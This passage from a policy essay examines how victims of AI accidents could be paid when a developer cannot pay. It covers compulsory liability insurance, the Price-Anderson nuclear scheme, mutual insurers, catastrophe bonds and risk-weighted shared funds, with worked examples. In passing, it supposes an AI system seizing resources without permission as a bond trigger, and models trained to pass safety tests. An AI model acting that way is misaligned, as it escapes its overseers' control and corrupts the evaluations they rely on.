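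These uncertainties differ so much between types of harm that using one provisional percentage for everybody may be a mistake. Companies that lost data in a single hack might all come forward within six months, while people harmed by hidden flaws in AI-written software might appear over ten years. A fund could give each group its own share of the money and its own reserve, and release the hacking reserve much sooner. If the split turned out to be wrong, one group would be paid a higher percentage than the other, so the fund could also keep a small common reserve and use it at the end to narrow the gap.

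## Would mandatory insurance pay the victims and stop the race?

Almost every American state makes drivers carry liability insurance, because few drivers could pay for a serious crash themselves. A law could require the same of AI developers, so that victims could collect from an insurer when the developer ran out of money. Supporters also expect such a law to prevent accidents, an effect economists have studied since the 1980s.

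### Why a company with few assets takes too little care

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied a company that could cause harm h but owns only y. The company chooses how much to spend on care, x, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. Because the company cannot lose more than it owns, it chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. Someone who also counted the victims' losses would minimise x + p(x) × h.

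Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm and the company owns $10 million. Spending $1.5 million on care would cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 2%. The expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) would fall from $5 million to $2 million, so society would save $3 million by spending $1.5 million. But the company can lose only the $10 million it owns, so its own expected loss would fall from $0.5 million to $0.2 million. It would spend $1.5 million to save $0.3 million.

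Now suppose the law makes the company insure for the full $100 million. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is $5 million if the company takes no care and $2 million if it does. An insurer that can check whether the company takes care will offer both prices. The company will then take care, because care and the lower premium together cost $3.5 million, which is less than the $5 million premium it would otherwise pay.

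An insurer that cannot tell careful companies from careless ones has to charge them all the same premium. Companies then save nothing by being careful, so the insurer expects no care and charges $5 million. The insurance would pay victims in full, but accidents would be no rarer and could become more common. If the same safety improvement cost only $0.2 million, an uninsured company would pay for it to save $0.3 million of its own money, but a fully insured company would not. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot.

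A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder bears, restores some of the incentive to take precautions. If the company had to bear the first $10 million, it would again gain $0.3 million from safety and would buy the $0.2 million precaution, though not the $1.5 million one. The insurer should still pay victims the whole sum and then collect the deductible from the company. Otherwise the victims would have to compete with the company's other creditors for that part.

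Compulsory insurance also affects which companies operate. A company that expects to earn $3 million might operate without insurance but would close if precautions and insurance cost $3.5 million. Closing would be a good result because the business costs more than it earns when the harm is included. But if the insurer lacked data and charged $8 million to be safe, a careful company expecting to earn $5 million would also close, even though its true cost was only $3.5 million.

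A law could instead require a company to hold a minimum amount of assets. Kim and Koh showed in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* that the best policy can depend on whether care reduces the probability of harm or its size. When care reduces the size, the best policy may even be to ban judgment-proof companies outright. An AI developer can reduce both, since testing a model makes an accident less likely and a working off switch limits the damage.

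Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to post bonds, which are financial guarantees against environmental damage. About 6% of producers left the market, mainly small ones with poor environmental records, and environmental outcomes improved sharply. The result may not carry over to AI, because an AI model is harder to inspect than an oil well.

### What a mandate would have to specify

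If the law is vaguely worded, a developer could comply by buying a cheap policy that pays victims almost nothing.

Lawmakers would have to decide which developers must buy insurance and how much. Small developers are the most likely to be unable to pay for an ordinary accident, but a minimum level of cover suited to a frontier developer would put most of them out of business. The required cover could rise with the number of users and how much the system can do unsupervised.

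Under a policy with a limit of $4 million "per claim", 50 lawsuits over one faulty model might have to share a single $4 million, because insurers often treat all the lawsuits that follow from one error as one claim. An annual aggregate limit can run out if the developer has two accidents in the same year, unless the law makes the developer buy more cover after the first.

Under a claims-made policy, the insurer generally pays only for claims made while the policy is in force. A failed developer stops paying premiums, so the fourth victim, who discovers the harm two years late, may have no policy to claim on. The law could require developers to prepay for several more years of cover.

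The law must also define the covered events. Liability policies usually cover accidents, so an insurer can argue that the developer chose the harmful design on purpose. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of claims that its social media products were addictive, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Insurers could make the same argument about claims that a chatbot harmed someone's mental health. Some technology policies cover the acts of a "user", and a policy that defines a user as an employee or contractor may not cover an AI agent that acts on its own.

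Exclusions change how much each victim receives as well as the total paid. Suppose the small developer with $3 million has a $4 million policy that excludes hacking by AI agents. The injured person and the hospital share the $4 million in proportion to their claims, and all three victims then share the $3 million in proportion to what they are still owed. The hacked firm receives $2.25 million. It would receive $3.5 million if the policy had no exclusion, and $1.5 million if there were no policy. So even an excluded victim gains from the policy, because the insurer's payments to the other victims reduce their claims on the developer's own assets.

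If defence costs count towards the limit and the lawyers cost $1 million, only $3 million of the policy reaches victims. They then recover 50% of their losses instead of 58%. A mandate can require insurers to pay defence costs on top of the minimum cover.

Victims also need the right to claim directly from the insurer. Without it, they may have to win a judgment against an insolvent company first. The law should also stop the insurer from refusing to pay them because the developer broke the terms of the policy, for example by hiding a bad test result. Compulsory car insurance often works this way. The insurer pays the victim and then tries to recover the money from the driver. An insurer would recover little from an insolvent developer, so it would have a good reason to check the test results before selling the policy.

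Finally, the insurer has to be able to pay. Many large companies own a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive brings in no outside money, but it can help victims because the parent's bank and suppliers generally cannot take what the captive needs to pay claims. But captives sometimes lend their money back to the parent, and that money would be lost if the parent failed. If the law allows captives, it should forbid such loans.

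### Can insurers make developers safer?

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that insurers should have a central role in AI regulation. Under several recent bills, licensed private organisations would check whether frontier developers manage risk properly. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own checkers, giving the checkers a reason to be lenient. An insurer would have less reason to be lenient, because it would lose its own money if it approved a dangerous developer.

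Weil would have the government set the minimum cover and check that insurers are solvent, but leave them to judge the technology. Insurers could base premiums on the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how customers use the model. A major new training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a new assessment, and a developer whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more. CSIS replies that licensed checkers would be under public supervision and that insurers could use their findings. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the licensing model, paid for the CSIS report.

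Weil concedes that an insurer also could not pay for an extreme catastrophe, so the premium would not reflect that risk. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and would hold them liable for false ones. He would also keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums leave out.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, bases a proposal on the rules for nuclear power. Only developers would be liable for defined catastrophes, even if they had been careful, and the law would cap total liability. Trout argues that a cap keeps insurance affordable and that raising it far above $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful.

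Two of these rules could hurt victims. The cap would prevent them from recovering anything above it, even from a developer that could pay. Making only the developer liable would end their claims against others, such as a rich cloud company that helped launch the model. That is fair only if the insurance is large enough to replace what those other defendants would have paid.

Trout's later work, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), looks more closely at whether frontier developers are judgment-proof. The most commercial cover any one company can buy appears to be about $20 billion. Google or Microsoft could pay that much without insurance, so insuring them would do little to correct the problem in Shavell's model. Trout thought in 2025 that a loss of that size might ruin Anthropic, but Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity by September 2026. Trout works for the Artificial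 Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but the finding about Google and Microsoft does not obviously help its business.

Trout still favours a mandate, because competition and overconfidence also lead developers to neglect rare disasters. He would require the few frontier developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude.

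| | Weil | Trout |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Frontier developers | Only the few at the frontier |
| Harm covered | Losses from the developer's operations that insurers can afford | Named catastrophes |
| Cap on liability | No | Yes, in the 2024 proposal |
| Who sells the cover | Competing insurers | Probably one specialist insurer, and no captives |

Trout compares this with a broad mandate that requires many developers to carry around $100 million of cover each, which he expects to do little for safety. But the broad mandate would do more for victims. It would pay all three in full, provided the policy covered their losses. The $2 billion mandate would not apply to the small developer in the running example and would add less than 2% to Anthropic's liquidity.

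The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would improve safety. According to CSIS, they base this on the record of insurance against hacking. Those insurers competed by offering low prices and broad cover, and imposed shallow security requirements that they often failed to enforce. They may also have helped finance the criminals by reimbursing ransoms. Schwarcz and Wolff also expect insurers to struggle to tell one AI developer's risk from another's. In Shavell's model, this is when insurance leads the insured to take less care.

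Trout replies that insurers can make cover conditional on specific precautions, as when they require businesses to use more than a password to log in. Even a crude premium based on size and industry would make a company pay for expanding a risky business. He also points out that the 2017 NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of their premiums that year.

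That last figure shows that insurers charged enough, which is an encouraging sign that they can stay solvent. But Schwarcz and Wolff object that policyholders did not become much safer, and an insurer can make a profit without changing that. Their argument is the stronger one until insurers can measure AI risk. Victims would still benefit from the payouts, because an insurer has to pay valid claims even if it is bad at checking how safe its policyholders are.

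### What insurers will sell

Insurers were moving away from covering AI risks in 2026. State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related losses from business policies, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. More than 60 insurance groups had filed for such exclusions. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed wording that would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant might lose its cover merely because a lawsuit mentions AI.

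Insurers will not use every approved exclusion. AIG said it had no plans to use the one it had filed for, and Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that if they excluded AI, it would advise clients to buy elsewhere. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that policies already pay some AI claims and that a specialist market will grow, as one did for hacking. Most of the AI risk that insurers now carry is in policies that do not mention AI, so courts will have to decide what those policies cover.

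Policies written for AI have low limits. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC up to $50 million. Munich Re's limit for errors by AI models is also $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay authors five times that amount in a single settlement.

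Specialist insurers told the Journal that the largest AI companies' potential liabilities were in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers have an interest in high estimates, and potential liabilities are not court awards. But even if liabilities were only $10 billion, $300 million would pay victims 3 cents on the dollar.

George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". This is partly because insurers rely on most customers having no accident in a given year, and a thousand businesses using the same faulty model could all have losses at once. Past losses are also a poor guide to future ones, since they range from about 800 Canadian dollars for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

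A mandate would guarantee insurers customers, but it would not by itself create the capital to pay claims. Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of roughly 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects nobody to sell cover above about $500 million. His proposed $2 billion minimum would therefore depend on developers forming their own mutual insurer, or on the government making insurers share the risk. If lawmakers required that much cover before either existed, they could accidentally ban frontier development.

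Smaller policies are much more realistic. Insurance for technology companies' errors typically costs 0.3% to 3% of the limit each year, or $12,000 to $120,000 for $4 million of cover. A developer with $3 million could afford that, although a policy at the lower price might well exclude AI.

### Does any jurisdiction require this cover?

No jurisdiction appears to require frontier developers to insure against the harm their models cause to other people. Weil describes such a requirement as a proposal, and CSIS's survey of the United States, the European Union, Britain and China mentions no existing one. China issued guidelines in March 2026 that encourage technology insurance, including cover for AI, but do not require it.

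California requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to show that they could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, recommended requiring insurance for certain other AI applications. Because such requirements apply to particular uses of AI, they would not necessarily apply to the company that trained the model.

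The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest frontier developers hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. It does not require insurance, and Weil says Congress would have to amend it to do so. Illinois and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to be audited but not insured. Connecticut will test a voluntary scheme from July 2027 that lets developers use the result as evidence in court if their system passes an inspection.

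An Ohio bill goes further and would have courts presume that a certified developer is not liable for the harms its certificate covers. Victims would need strong evidence of misconduct or concealment to overcome that presumption. Since a liability insurer pays only what its policyholder owes, such a law could leave victims with no insurance money, however large the policy.

By contrast, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would make a frontier developer liable for a catastrophe without proof that it had been careless. The bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, or major disruption of critical infrastructure.

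The bill makes cases easier to win, but it does not require the developer to have insurance or any minimum assets, so a winning claimant might still collect very little. It helps somewhat by making every frontier developer that contributed to the model liable for the whole loss. If a company modified a richer company's model and then failed, victims could collect everything from the richer one. If the failed company had trained the model alone, they would have no other developer to collect from. The three victims in the running example would gain nothing from the bill, because their $12 million of losses is far too small to count as a catastrophe.

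The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing law would work better than new rules. But she reports that courts have not settled when the developer is responsible for a model's actions and when the user is. That uncertainty makes insurance harder to price and claims harder to win. Relying on existing law also does nothing for victims when the developer cannot pay.

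### A policy can start a race of its own

Suppose the small developer has $3 million of its own and a $4 million policy that covers all three claims. That makes $7 million available for $12 million of claims, or about 58 cents on the dollar instead of 25. But if the victims collect in the order they win judgment, the hospital still receives nothing, because the two claimants ahead of it are together owed $8 million.

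A $9 million policy would pay every claimant in full, so they would have no reason to race. In a real accident, however, they would still have reason to hurry because they would not know at first how much the claims totaled.

A law that requires insurance can also set how the insurer must divide the money. The table compares three methods with the usual practice of paying claimants in the order they win judgments. In the first three rows, claimants still race for the developer's own $3 million, with the person first and the hospital last.

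| How the $4 million policy pays | Injured person | Hacked firm | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order of judgment | $2 million | $5 million | $0 |
| In order of judgment, up to $1.5 million each | $2 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| Same percentage to each | $2 million | $3.67 million | $1.33 million |
| Same percentage to each, and the developer's own $3 million divided the same way | $1.17 million | $3.5 million | $2.33 million |

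A limit for each claimant, as in the second row, is simple, and car insurers have long used one. It stops the first claimant to win from taking the whole policy, but it works only when there are few victims. If 100 people each had losses of more than $1.5 million, the policy would run out on the third. To leave something for all 100, the limit would have to be $40,000 each. Someone with a severe injury would then get far too little if the other 99 never claimed. The hacked firm might also try to collect several payments by claiming through its subsidiaries.

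A pro rata clause is better suited to an unknown number of victims. Germany already applies such a rule to liability insurance generally. The European Parliament proposed one for AI in 2020, in a draft regulation that would have required operators of high-risk AI systems to carry insurance. The draft would have capped total compensation for deaths and injuries from one operation of a system at €2 million, and given each victim a proportionate share if claims exceeded the cap. The European Commission did not adopt the draft. Its own later proposal on AI liability did not require insurance, and the Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025.

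An American mandate would have to specify that an insurer following the clause is not at fault for refusing a settlement offer in order to save money for the other victims. Otherwise, rules like the Stowers doctrine in Texas, which penalises insurers for refusing a reasonable offer, could apply. The mandate should also let the insurer make small hardship payments.

An insurer that does not want to divide the money itself can pay the full limit into court and bring all the claimants into one case, a procedure called interpleader. In 1964, a Greyhound bus hit a truck in California, killing two people and injuring more than 30. The truck driver had only $20,000 of cover, which his insurer paid into a federal court. In *State Farm v. Tashire* (1967), the US Supreme Court held that the insurer could do this before anyone had won a judgment. But the Court did not let the federal court take over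 the victims' lawsuits against the driver, the bus company and others, because the insurer had deposited only $20,000.

The same limit would apply after an AI accident. Victims could no longer race for the $4 million, but they could still race for the developer's other assets. The court would also need to identify the claimants and have a rule for dividing the deposit. If the law made interpleader compulsory, it should require the insurer to keep paying for the developer's defence after the deposit. Otherwise the developer would have to pay its lawyers from the $3 million the victims hope to share.

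Neither a deposit nor a pro rata clause protects the fourth victim by itself, so the law would also have to require a reserve for late claims.

The last row of the table requires the developer's own assets to come under the same rule as the policy. A bankruptcy court can do this if it controls both. An American court took control of the insurance money after the OGA Charters bus crash. A mandate could make this easier by requiring the insurer to tell the court about every claim it knows of and to stop paying individual claimants once a bankruptcy case begins.

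## Would a pooled fund pay the victims and stop the race?

Insurers sell far less cover than a frontier developer might need after a worst-case accident. A pooled fund would raise more by charging other developers, and some proposals would also take money from investors or the government. The United States has had such an arrangement for nuclear accidents since the 1970s, and several of the AI proposals borrow from it.

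### How nuclear operators pay for one another's accidents

The Price-Anderson Act became law in 1957, when utilities were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could ruin them. Under the Act, a reactor's owner takes on all the damages that courts award to the public for an accident. After a severe release of radiation, the owner also gives up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that the owner was careless.

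Ordinary insurance pays first. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of liability cover, the most that insurers will sell. That cover cost a site with one reactor about $1.1 million on average in 2025, according to *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors.

If the damage is greater, the owner of every large reactor in the country owes a retrospective premium to cover an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) counts 95 reactors in the scheme, so this second layer can raise about $15 billion. With the insurance and a possible 5% surcharge, the total comes to about $16.3 billion.

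Suppose an accident does $5 billion of damage. Insurance pays $0.5 billion, and reactor owners owe the other $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so the money would arrive over two years. Collecting the whole second layer would take more than six years.

Victims might not have to wait that long. Under the statute (OpenJurist, *42 U.S.C. § 2210*), the Commission can ask Congress to advance the money, or can borrow it from the Treasury with Congress's approval. It repays the money as the premiums come in. The Commission can also guarantee the premium of an owner that cannot pay. In return, it can demand a lien on the plant and its revenue, and the owner's consent to losing its licence.

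The owner's liability is capped at the total of the two layers. If a court finds that the damage may exceed this cap, the President has 90 days to send Congress a plan for compensating everyone in full. The Act commits Congress to take whatever action it decides is necessary but does not specify where the money would come from. In *Duke Power* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the cap, partly because it thought an assured fund and this commitment were a fair substitute for the right to sue a utility that might be unable to pay.

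The commitment could matter a lot. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. The Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, so victims would depend on Congress for nearly half of their losses.

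### One court, and a limit on early payments

Price-Anderson also changes how courts handle victims' claims. The federal district court for the area where the accident happened can hear all the lawsuits, and the defendant or the Commission can move cases there from state courts. If the claims will probably exceed the first layer, the chief judge can appoint a panel of judges to combine similar cases and decide which kinds to hear first.

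Any interested person can ask the court to find that the damage may exceed the cap. Once the court makes that finding, insurers and owners together can pay out no more than about $2.4 billion, or 15% of the cap, without its approval. The court can approve more only if it is satisfied that the payments follow a distribution plan or would not interfere with one. The plan has to set aside money for personal injuries, property damage and injuries that people may discover later. Meanwhile, the court can halt payments, stop claimants from enforcing judgments and allow partial payments before it knows the total.

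If an AI fund held $10 billion and faced $25 billion of claims, each claimant's fair share would be 40% of their claim. Under the 15% rule, the first claimants could collect at most $1.5 billion before the court approved a plan. Even if they were paid in full, $8.5 billion would remain for the other $23.5 billion of claims, enough to pay about 36% of each. Without the rule, the early claimants could take the whole $10 billion.

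The rule has a gap, because it does not restrict payments until the court has made its finding. The scale of the damage may be clear within days of a reactor accident, but a fault in an AI model might come to light one customer at a time. The fund could then pay many claims in full before anyone realised that it would run short.

The law also allows emergency payments without requiring recipients to give up their claims. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and some families returned what they had not spent. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, including litigation costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

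No accident has ever used up the first layer, so no owner has yet had to pay a retrospective premium. The scheme is carefully drafted, but nobody knows how well it would work after a disaster. It also mostly leaves the court to decide who is paid first. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Priority Rules on Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2026), German nuclear law has no priority rules either, but it lets the government issue temporary ones if a catastrophe exhausts the money.

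### Who would pay into an AI fund

Friedman proposes requiring frontier developers to cover one another's unpaid damages, which he calls shared residual liability. This resembles the second layer of the nuclear scheme without the first. Each developer's share might depend on its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

The insurance guaranty associations on which he bases the idea promise much less. They usually cap what a member owes each year at 2% of its premiums or less, and many pay no more than $300,000 on most claims.

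A mutual insurer would collect money before a disaster. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026), an article in Lawfare, proposes one that would enforce safety standards, review members' accidents and pay for shared research. All three authors work for the AI insurer AIUC. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the mutual more fully, as a not-for-profit company owned by the developers it insures. Its authors expect members to supply most of the money because commercial insurers could not.

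Their main precedent is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that they credit with helping nuclear operators regulate themselves. But the insurance it provides under the Commission's rules pays to stabilise and decontaminate an operator's own site, while commercial insurers cover harm to the public. The mutual is therefore good evidence that competitors can supervise one another, but weaker evidence that they would compensate strangers generously.

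Shipowners' mutuals, known as P&I clubs, do cover harm to other people, and they insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Their rules have traditionally let a club withhold reimbursement until the shipowner has paid the victim. In 1990 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that cargo owners could not collect from the clubs of insolvent shipowners, because the shipowners had never paid them. Parliament has since overridden such rules in most insurance, but in marine policies only for deaths and injuries. A law that created an AI mutual would need to ban such rules.

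In the working paper *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes three tiers. Developers would have to buy private insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. Far more of the cost of a disaster could fall on taxpayers than under the nuclear scheme, in which the industry shares the large losses.

Catastrophe bonds take money from investors instead. The money sits in a trust, and investors receive interest every year but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and estimates that investors would want another four to six times that for taking the risk, so developers would pay 10% to 14% of the bonds' value each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide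 $350 million to $500 million, perhaps growing to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

Olivia and Gábor Erdélyi proposed a different kind of fund in 2020. They were mainly concerned with harm that nobody could have foreseen, for which courts might hold no one liable. Their AI guarantee scheme, funded at least partly by the industry, would compensate people whose claims are very hard or impossible to win in court. Someone harmed by a developer that had taken reasonable care might receive money from this fund but nothing from Friedman's, which pays only damages that a developer legally owes.

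A federal backstop would follow the terrorism insurance programme that Congress created in 2002, after the September 11th attacks led insurers to withdraw cover. After a large enough attack, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's further losses, until the total reaches $100 billion. For example, if an insurer with $1 billion of premiums lost $1.2 billion, it would pay $400 million and the government would pay $800 million. The programme has never paid for an attack.

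| Scheme | Who pays | When | How much | Who controls payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | Insurers, then all owners of large reactors | Mostly after the accident | Up to about $16.3 billion | A federal court |
| Friedman | Other frontier developers | After the disaster | The whole shortfall, in shares based on risk | Courts decide liability, and a statute would settle the rest |
| Mutual insurer | Its members | In advance, with possible extra charges later | Up to the limits of its policies | The insurer, which the members own |
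| Stetler | Insurers, an industry pool and the government | Premiums in advance, federal money afterwards | Recurring losses from the pool, extreme ones from the government | A different body for each tier |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | In advance, into a trust | $350 million to $500 million at first | Whoever applies the bond's definition of a disaster |
| The Erdélyis' scheme | At least partly the AI industry | Depends on the scheme's wider aims | Not fixed | The scheme's managers |
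| Terrorism-style backstop | Insurers, then the government | After the disaster | 80% of insurers' losses above their deductibles | Insurers pay victims and claim from the Treasury |

The last column affects victims as much as the amount does. A mutual's owners would save money whenever it rejected a claim, so claimants would need a right to appeal to a court. A terrorism-style backstop reimburses insurers, so it would not help the victims of a developer that had no insurance.

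Whether and how quickly a bond pays depends on how its contract defines a disaster. Relying on a court judgment is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system seizing more than a certain amount of resources without permission, would release the money quickly, but a disaster that took another form might release nothing. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) finds that AI still lacks a suitable measure. The contract would also have to send the money directly to victims, because lenders and suppliers might take a share if it went to the insolvent developer.

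### Dividing a $60 billion shortfall

Suppose a frontier developer causes a disaster, loses everything it owns and still leaves its victims $60 billion short. A law like Friedman's divides the shortfall among four other developers, whose risk weights are 40, 30, 20 and 10. Each one owes

shortfall × its own weight ÷ the sum of all the weights.

The four bills are $24 billion, $18 billion, $12 billion and $6 billion. But the second developer can pay only $10 billion, so $8 billion is missing. If the other three have to cover it, they split it in proportion to their weights, which add up to 70. The first therefore owes an additional 40/70 of the $8 billion, or about $4.6 billion.

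| Developer | Weight | First bill | Share of the missing $8 billion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | $24 billion | $4.6 billion | $28.6 billion |
| Second | 30 | $18 billion | – | $10 billion |
| Third | 20 | $12 billion | $2.3 billion | $14.3 billion |
| Fourth | 10 | $6 billion | $1.1 billion | $7.1 billion |

The extra bill can ruin a developer that could have paid its original bill. Suppose the first developer has $26 billion. It could have paid $24 billion, but it cannot pay $28.6 billion, so it hands over all $26 billion and fails. The third developer must then pay $16 billion and the fourth $8 billion. If the fourth has exactly $8 billion, it is also left with nothing, although neither it nor the first developer caused the disaster.

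Capping what each member owes stops this chain of failures. If no developer could owe more than its first bill, the victims would receive $52 billion of the $60 billion, and the first developer would survive. The nuclear law sets such a cap. The Commission can also guarantee an owner's unpaid premium, so the government can cover the gap when an owner fails.

### A disaster that hurts every member

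The third developer in the example has $20 billion available, so the four together have $64 billion, enough to cover the $60 billion shortfall. But a disaster that left so much unpaid would probably frighten customers and investors away from AI companies in general, and regulators might order similar models offline. If the shock halved what each of the four could pay, the pool would raise $32 billion, about 53% of the shortfall, and all four would have nothing left.

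American deposit insurance had a similar problem after the financial crisis of 2008, when so many banks failed that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's fund ended 2009 about $21 billion below zero. The Corporation made the surviving banks pay three years of premiums in advance, which raised about $46 billion. But it had around 8,000 insured institutions to charge and could also have borrowed from the Treasury.

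An AI pool would have only a few members. In the nuclear scheme, each reactor contributes about 1% of the retrospective premiums, though some companies own many reactors. People also still need electricity after an accident. In the hypothetical AI pool, one developer pays 40% of the bill. If that developer caused the disaster, the pool would lose that developer's share.

Collecting contributions in advance avoids much of this danger if the fund holds safe assets and does not lend to its members, but it is slow. A 1% levy on a developer with $68 billion of revenue, Anthropic's annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, would raise $680 million a year, so the developer would take almost 15 years to contribute $10 billion. The fund could borrow against future levies, but after an industry-wide shock few lenders other than a government might accept those levies as collateral.

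Bonds can also still pay out after the shock, because the investors' money is already in the trust. But they are expensive for large amounts. At 10% to 14% a year, $60 billion of cover would cost $6 billion to $8.4 billion annually. Trout and colleagues note that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of insurance cover against hacking.

### Would developers take less care?

A developer that expects others to pay for its accidents has less reason to prevent them. Friedman replies that the pool should pay only after the developer has spent all its own money. Suppose a developer with $10 billion could cause a $50 billion disaster. It would lose all $10 billion with or without the pool, so the pool would not make it less careful. If the pool instead paid everything above a fixed $4 billion, the developer would have only $4 billion to lose.

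Friedman still sees a case for sometimes using a lower threshold, since a failing developer might be close to an important safety discovery, or its staff and models might pass to a less responsible owner. He suggests the developer could repay the pool over time. But a regulator would struggle to tell which companies were close to such discoveries, and a company can often keep operating in Chapter 11 while its shareholders lose their investment. It therefore seems better for the pool to wait until the developer has run out of money.

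The other developers would also have a reason to watch their competitor, because they might have to pay for its mistakes. Friedman expects them to share safety tools and agree on audits, and he suggests an explicit exemption from competition law to make clear that this is legal. The exemption would need tight limits, because companies that can jointly set safety standards could also use them to keep out a cheaper rival. Another problem is that no developer wants a competitor inspecting its newest model. An independent inspector who reported only on safety would reduce both problems.

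Studies of pollution insurance offer some indirect evidence on whether shared cover makes companies careless. Trout reviews these studies and concludes that insurance can weaken precautions against small, frequent spills but appears to strengthen them against rare disasters, such as leaks from underground storage tanks. As with the Texas oil wells, the finding may not apply to AI unless the pool's members have access to good tests.

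### Careful developers and new ones

A careful developer may fairly ask why it should pay for a careless competitor. Friedman's answer is risk weights, which can greatly change what a developer owes. If the developer with a weight of 40 reduced its weight to 20, its share of the $60 billion would fall from $24 billion to $15 billion, and the other three would owe more.

The weights must reflect how careful each developer is, though. Computing power, model size and revenue mainly measure how big a developer is, so two developers of the same size would owe the same even if only one tested its models properly. Adding independent safety test results and accident records to the formula would help. But developers would then have a reason to train their models to pass the tests, and to lobby over the formula, since a lower weight for one means a higher bill for the rest. Price-Anderson avoids that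 dispute by charging the same for each large reactor, but it gives owners no discount for a good safety record.

Start-ups will also find it hard to attract investors if they might one day be billed for another company's $60 billion disaster. Trout argues that compulsory insurance keeps premiums and barriers to entry low because every company, including the safest, has to join. This argument is stronger for a mutual with known premiums than for a fund that can send its members an unlimited bill after a disaster.

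The nuclear law excuses reactors with a capacity below 100 megawatts from retrospective premiums, and an AI law could set a similar minimum size for developers. Some developers might then stay just below the minimum. Others might divide their work among several companies, so the law would have to count a corporate group as one developer. If the pool covered only its members' accidents, people harmed by a developer below the minimum would get nothing from it.

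### Open-weight and foreign developers

Every large American reactor has a licence and a known owner. But once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run copies of it, and the developer may have earned nothing from them. A foreign developer may have no American office or bank account. If the pool excludes such models, their victims receive nothing from it, but if it covers them, its members pay for accidents caused by companies that never contributed.

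Other schemes have accepted that unfairness to protect victims. In Britain, motor insurers jointly pay people injured by uninsured drivers and pass the cost on to their customers. The oil pollution funds charge the companies that receive oil, not shipowners, so victims can claim compensation regardless of which flag the tanker flew.

An AI fund could likewise charge cloud companies for the computing power that customers use to run AI models, including foreign models and models with published weights. The charge would fall on harmless uses and miss anyone who ran a model on their own machine. It would reach many more models than a membership list of five American developers would, but it would do little to reward developers for being careful.

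### Caps can leave victims worse off

Supporters of a liability cap argue that victims are better off with a guaranteed fund than with an unlimited claim against a company that may have no money. This trade is reasonable only if the developer could not pay the victims' claims.

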